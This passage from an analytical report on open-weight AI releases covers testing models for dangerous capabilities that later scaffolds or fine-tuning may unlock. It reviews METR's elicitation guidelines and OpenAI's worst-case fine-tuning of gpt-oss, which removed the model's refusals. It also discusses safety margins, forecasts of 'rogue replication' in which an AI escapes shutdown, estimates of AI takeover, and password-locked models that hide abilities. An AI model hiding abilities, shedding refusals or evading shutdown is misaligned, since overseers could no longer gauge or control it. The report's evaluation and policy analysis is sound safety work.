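Because nobody can withdraw open weights, legitimate users can also rely on keeping them. A hospital or a public broadcaster can keep using a model after its developer closes down, raises its prices or loses interest. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa identify cassava diseases with a model that runs offline on a phone.

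AISI adds that open weights make models more transparent, let many people test them for faults and reduce the power of a few companies. Moonshot argues that they also help defenders, because more organisations can check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines. This is probably a benefit, though the NCSC's reports suggest that many of the organisations most at risk don't yet check their software this way.

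A small model can provide some of these benefits without coming near a dangerous threshold, as the cassava example shows. The hardest decisions concern the few most capable models. Özcan and colleagues therefore reject a single choice between open and closed for all models, and in *Beyond the Binary* they propose tiers in which a developer may publish a model's weights only after showing that the risks are manageable. Above a safety threshold, access could be limited to approved researchers, who would either download the weights or work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving a copy. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

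They add that developers need not withdraw existing models, many of which may pose little risk. Someone approved to download a model's weights can leak them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A controlled environment is safer in this respect because the developer can still close it.

Greenblatt concludes that, at the estimated 100,000 deaths a year, publishing such models would do more harm than good if one counted only the ordinary benefits. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubts that open weights are worth that much to the economy. But Greenblatt also sees a roughly 30% chance that AI systems eventually take control from people. Open weights could reduce this larger danger by letting researchers outside the AI companies study and modify the models, and by letting the public see what AI can do.

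Greenblatt thinks this benefit probably outweighs the deaths, but is too uncertain to justify campaigning for such releases. On these assumptions, even a small reduction in the chance of a takeover would save many lives. A reader who thinks a takeover is much less likely, or that outside research does little to prevent one, should conclude the opposite. One commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models in future. The benefit would also shrink if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

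Greenblatt's conclusion applies only up to a certain level of capability. Open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. A developer who accepts this reasoning has to know how close a model is to those levels before publishing it. If later fine-tuning or scaffolds push the model past them, the harm may outweigh the benefits that justified the release, and the developer cannot undo it.

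## Testing before release for capabilities that become reachable later

The main reply to the argument is that evaluators can allow for later gains. Before release, they can improve the model much as outsiders will afterwards, and test the improved version. To allow for gains they can't reproduce, they can start taking precautions while the model is still some distance below the threshold. If both methods worked well, a developer could publish a model's weights knowing that people would later get more capability out of them, and still have good reason to expect that capability to stay below the threshold.

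### METR's procedure for elicitation

METR wrote guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making evaluators do all of that work first. Evaluators improve the agent on a set of development tasks and keep a separate set of test tasks for the final score.

Evaluators begin with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They also give it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks that are too long for its context window. If the evaluators have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the highest-scoring one.

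Next, they study the attempts that still fail and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix exists and would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success |
| Trade-off: a fix for this task might cause trouble on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |
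| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

The evaluators can stop improving the agent once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five most important causes.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 test tasks. Of its 60 failures, 12 are spurious, 8 are due to trade-offs and 40 are real. An ordinary test gives a score of 40. METR's procedure gives 52 if the evaluators correct only the spurious failures, and 60 if they also correct those due to trade-offs. If the threshold is 60, the model reaches it only with both corrections.

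Sorting failures this way means predicting which ones other people will soon fix. This would have worked fairly well in the ARC case, where the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning and its oldest moves. METR lists losing important information as a trade-off of shortening the record, so evaluators could have allowed for the problem without writing better software. Sorting would probably have worked less well for Gemini 2.5 Pro on olympiad problems. An evaluator could reasonably have classed the model's faulty proofs as real failures, but Huang and Yang's scaffold then corrected many of them.

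METR also describes warning signs that a test has gone wrong. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 across attempts at one task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluators have fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. Evaluators may choose which faulty runs to repeat, but if their choices lower the total score, that is a sign that someone is gaming the test.

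METR recommends checking the procedure by applying it to a familiar model such as GPT-4. Evaluators can also try it on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure doesn't uncover the ability, it might miss others.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR suggests checking these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score and comparing the projected performance with what people achieve. The results of such checks would be the best evidence for how large a margin should be.

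When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In July 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series added a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, intended to make risk assessments better calibrated.

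Even a simple checklist would have caught some past omissions. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing under its safety policy and found that some evaluations had not used basic techniques that were already well known, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

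### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI went much further before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report training the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build an equally good model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which were probably better than most attackers' methods.

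The researchers first produced a version of the model that almost never refused harmful requests and was otherwise about as capable as before. This mattered because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. The normal model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to search the web and to do tasks in the subject, including finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that also did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

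On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It found fewer mistakes in protocols than human experts did. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, when both could search the web.

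For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 contest challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. They also tried training the model to imitate an early version of o3 and letting it choose among several possible actions at each step. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

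Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain in hacking ability partly to the training gpt-oss had already received. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals added nothing. Web searches rarely turned up anything useful. Most of the failures came from weaknesses not specific to hacking, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early on promising approaches.

METR would class some of these failures as spurious or as trade-offs, so an evaluator following its guidelines could have corrected them by hand and reported a higher score. OpenAI tried to remove the failures through training and counted any that remained against the model. OpenAI's score is better evidence of what an attacker could have done with similar training in 2025, while METR's method would have better accounted for the possibility that a later scaffold would fix the failures.

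These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. They had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way, so those models could probably have done better. This somewhat strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little, but it is not evidence about how dangerous gpt-oss might be in absolute terms.

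### What the gpt-oss test can and cannot bound

In the earlier notation, the experiment estimated A(0), the attainable capability at release, for an attacker with a budget of a few million dollars. Because OpenAI made a serious effort with strong methods, A(0) is unlikely to be much higher than the estimate. But the study does not set an upper bound on A(t) in later years, when people will have methods that OpenAI could not try in 2025.

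For example, training gpt-oss to imitate an early version of o3 did not help, but Song and colleagues later achieved large gains by training an older model to imitate newer teacher models. Someone could now repeat OpenAI's experiment with a teacher that did not exist when gpt-oss came out. Wallace and colleagues also used simple scaffolds with a browser or a command line, and they acknowledge that scaffolds that split work among several agents had done better in other studies. Lee and colleagues say that automated scaffold design became practical only around early 2026.

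Attackers may also be able to afford more attempts after a model's release. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. If the cost of an attempt fell by 90%, an attacker could make 367 attempts for what about 37 cost at release. An attacker may be able to make that many attempts on a private computer, but probably not on a live system.

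OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's original training data, and an attacker might try to put it back. Wallace and colleagues did not test this either, but they found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This suggests that restoring the material would not quickly make gpt-oss more capable in biology.

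The comparison with o3 also leaves the distance to the threshold unclear. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", but in July 2025 it was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. A model about level with o3 on some tests may therefore have been quite close to the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels even if no single release makes a large difference.

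### Choosing a safety margin

A safety margin is meant to cover capabilities that testing at release cannot find. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60% on a test. Evaluators who allow 8 points for later gains would raise the alarm at 52%, while those who allow 28 points would raise it at 32%.

These figures are only illustrative. The 8 points come from METR's attempt to improve GPT-4, and the 28 points come from the largest difference between scaffolds in Starace's study. Neither study measured later gains in a dangerous ability, and an 8-point gain on one test may not be comparable to an 8-point gain on another.

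A larger margin catches more crossings but also causes more false alarms, meaning alarms about models that never reach the threshold. A hypothetical group of 100 models, with 20 at each of five scores, illustrates the tradeoff. Over the following years, 40% of the models at each score gain nothing, 25% gain 5 points, 20% gain 10, 10% gain 20 and 5% gain 30.

| Score at release | Gain needed to reach 60 | Models that later cross, out of 20 | Alarm at 52? | Alarm at 32? |
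|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1 | No | No |
| 40 | 20 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 45 | 15 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 50 | 10 | 7 | No | Yes |
| 55 | 5 | 12 | Yes | Yes |

With the small margin, the evaluators raise 20 alarms, of which 8 are false, and miss 14 of the 26 crossings. With the large margin, they raise 80 alarms, of which 55 are false, and miss only one crossing. The larger margin therefore catches 13 more crossings but raises 47 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed crossing is more than about 3.6 times (47/13) as harmful as a false alarm.

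More generally, let p be the chance that a model will cross after release, F the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a missed crossing. If precautions would prevent the whole loss, they are worth taking when

pL > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + L).

If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, evaluators should raise an alarm whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 5%. In the example, that justifies an alarm for models that score 40 or more. For models that score 30, the chance is exactly 5%, so raising an alarm is as good as not raising one. This calculation requires knowing how likely later gains of each size are, and nobody has reliable estimates of that for dangerous abilities.

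An alarm also has different consequences for closed and open models. For a closed model, it usually leads to stronger safeguards, which the provider can relax if they prove unnecessary. These safeguards can still be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how a company can act before it is certain. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. On September 1, it reported in *Path to Astra* that further tests had led it to believe Astra had reached that level. The early warning was correct, but it concerned a new model before release, so the case doesn't show how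 well such warnings work for later gains in capability.

If a test raises an alarm about an open-weight model, the developer keeps the weights private, at least for a time. Researchers, companies and public bodies meanwhile go without the model's benefits, but the developer can still publish the weights later if new tests are reassuring or defences improve. If the tests miss a crossing, however, the developer cannot undo the release. At the same test score, the margin should therefore usually be larger for an open release than for a closed one, unless an equally capable open model is already available.

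Evaluators can reduce the margin they need by testing more thoroughly, but there is a limit to how small it can be. In the hypothetical example near the beginning, the margin would still have needed to be at least 25 points.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to quantify a safety margin. Its first safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between its models and a dangerous level. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced the fixed buffer in October 2024 with informal estimates of how further research would affect its models.

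A factor of six may also have been too small. If it refers to training computation, several techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey improved performance on at least one benchmark more than a sixfold increase in computation would have, although those were favourable cases.

Dropping the numerical safety margin makes a policy easier to follow but harder for outsiders to check. Even if it states no margin, a developer who publishes weights has to assume that the gap between the model's tested capabilities and the dangerous threshold is large enough. If the developer states its margin and the reasons for it, others can later compare that margin with the gains that actually occurred.

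### Forecasts of later gains

Forecasting how quickly post-training enhancements improve could give a better margin. Two researchers working with SaferAI, an organisation that develops quantitative risk assessments, extended Davidson and colleagues' survey to look for a trend over time. They wanted to allow for later enhancements when assessing open-weight models, and closed models that someone might steal. They produced some very rough estimates but mainly concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

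They proposed experiments to test how well different enhancements combine, which Davidson and colleagues had left open, and how much enhancements help with dangerous tasks, which an average over ordinary benchmarks may not show. Both proposals still make sense, because most later studies of scaffolds and fine-tuning also used harmless tasks.

In late 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two risks and limited its conclusions to the following six months. One risk was that AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of people and avoids being shut down. METR concluded that further development at OpenAI was unlikely to create either risk in that period if existing trends continued.

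METR first measured the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, which was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the horizon forward using many plausible combinations of starting point and growth rate, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already been using a similar model privately for some time. At the 97.5th percentile, the projected horizon for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value.

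Finally, METR thought that most reasonable versions of the projection would keep the time horizon below 20 hours, and that even a system with a 20-hour horizon would be too unreliable to pose either of the two risks. Agents had also tended to do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. METR acknowledged that a breakthrough in methods or an unusually large increase in computation could break the trend.

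Several checks reduced the risk that the starting point was too low. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, although performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which seemed to do worse than METR's own. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, too little to change the conclusion. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically.

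This was a forecast about the models OpenAI might develop next, and did not cover what outsiders might do with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in later years. METR also left out misuse, including help with biological weapons. Still, evaluators could use the same form of argument for a released model. They would measure its current performance, project the improvement expected from new scaffolds and fine-tuning, and state when the conclusion expires. For the projection, they would need records of how individual models improved at dangerous tasks, similar to the record of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement at software repair.

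An expiry date suits a closed model, because the provider can test it again when the date arrives and restrict it if necessary. With open weights, a six-month forecast covers only the first six months of the risk from publishing them.

### Company policies and laws

Most large developers have published policies on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them, along with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Seven of the policies include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests, and nine cover when to run evaluations.

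The rules differ most in when a developer has to look at a model again:

| Rules | When the developer assesses a model again | Is better elicitation a trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every 3 to 6 months, in a report on all its public models | Not by itself |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Before a new or significantly changed deployment | Not among the examples given |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | When a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Not by itself |
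| Microsoft | At least every six months | Yes |
| EU code of practice | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, and whenever the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined | Yes, if it undermines that case |
| SB 53 | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Not by itself |

To address this problem, Anthropic's previous policy required a comprehensive new assessment of a model after six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure the progress directly. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, drops this requirement, but Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model, including older ones.

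Companies largely decide how much new testing their old models get. The section on misaligned AI systems in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals mainly with two models and gives the others about a page. That can be reasonable, since an argument that the strongest model is safe often applies to weaker ones. But this approach would miss a case where someone had found a better scaffold for a particular old model.

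OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. OpenAI tests models with the best scaffolds available at the time and includes fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. These passages don't specify how far above the lower bound the true capability might be. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

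Google DeepMind looks further ahead by trying to test a model with the kind of scaffold that people are likely to build for it. But its commitment to reassess later versions of a model ends when it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. A rule like this would not suit open-weight models well, because they may still be widely used long after their developer has released a better one.

Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, considers the tools and scaffolds that a particular attacker could already use, and whether automated AI research might make later enhancements more likely. Microsoft runs checks every six months that explicitly cover progress in fine-tuning and tools. If a check shows that a model has leading capabilities, Microsoft examines it more closely.

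Of all these rules, the EU code comes closest to requiring an allowance for later gains. Companies that sign it must use state-of-the-art elicitation and keep assessing risks throughout a model's life. They must also apply a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and later capability improvements. If they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must act to prevent this before going ahead. Each company sets the size of its own margin, so two companies could judge the same model differently.

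SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It requires large developers to publish how they define and assess dangerous thresholds, and to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. It does not set a margin. A scaffold written by a third party does not seem to require a new report by itself, because the developer has not released a new or modified model. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices relate to this law and to the EU code (OpenAI, 2026).

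For open weights, the rules that apply before release matter most. A company that follows the EU code has to consider later improvements to the model while it can still keep the weights private. Retesting after release can't bring back copies that people have downloaded, but it can reveal that the model has crossed a threshold before an attack occurs. Software companies could then look for the flaws the model can find, governments could tighten the screening of DNA orders, and the developer could apply a larger safety margin to its next release.

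Anyone who can run an old open model can test it with new scaffolds, without the developer's permission and even after the developer has closed down. A public body such as AISI could keep a set of widely used open models and repeat the same dangerous-capability tests on them every six months, using the best methods known at the time.
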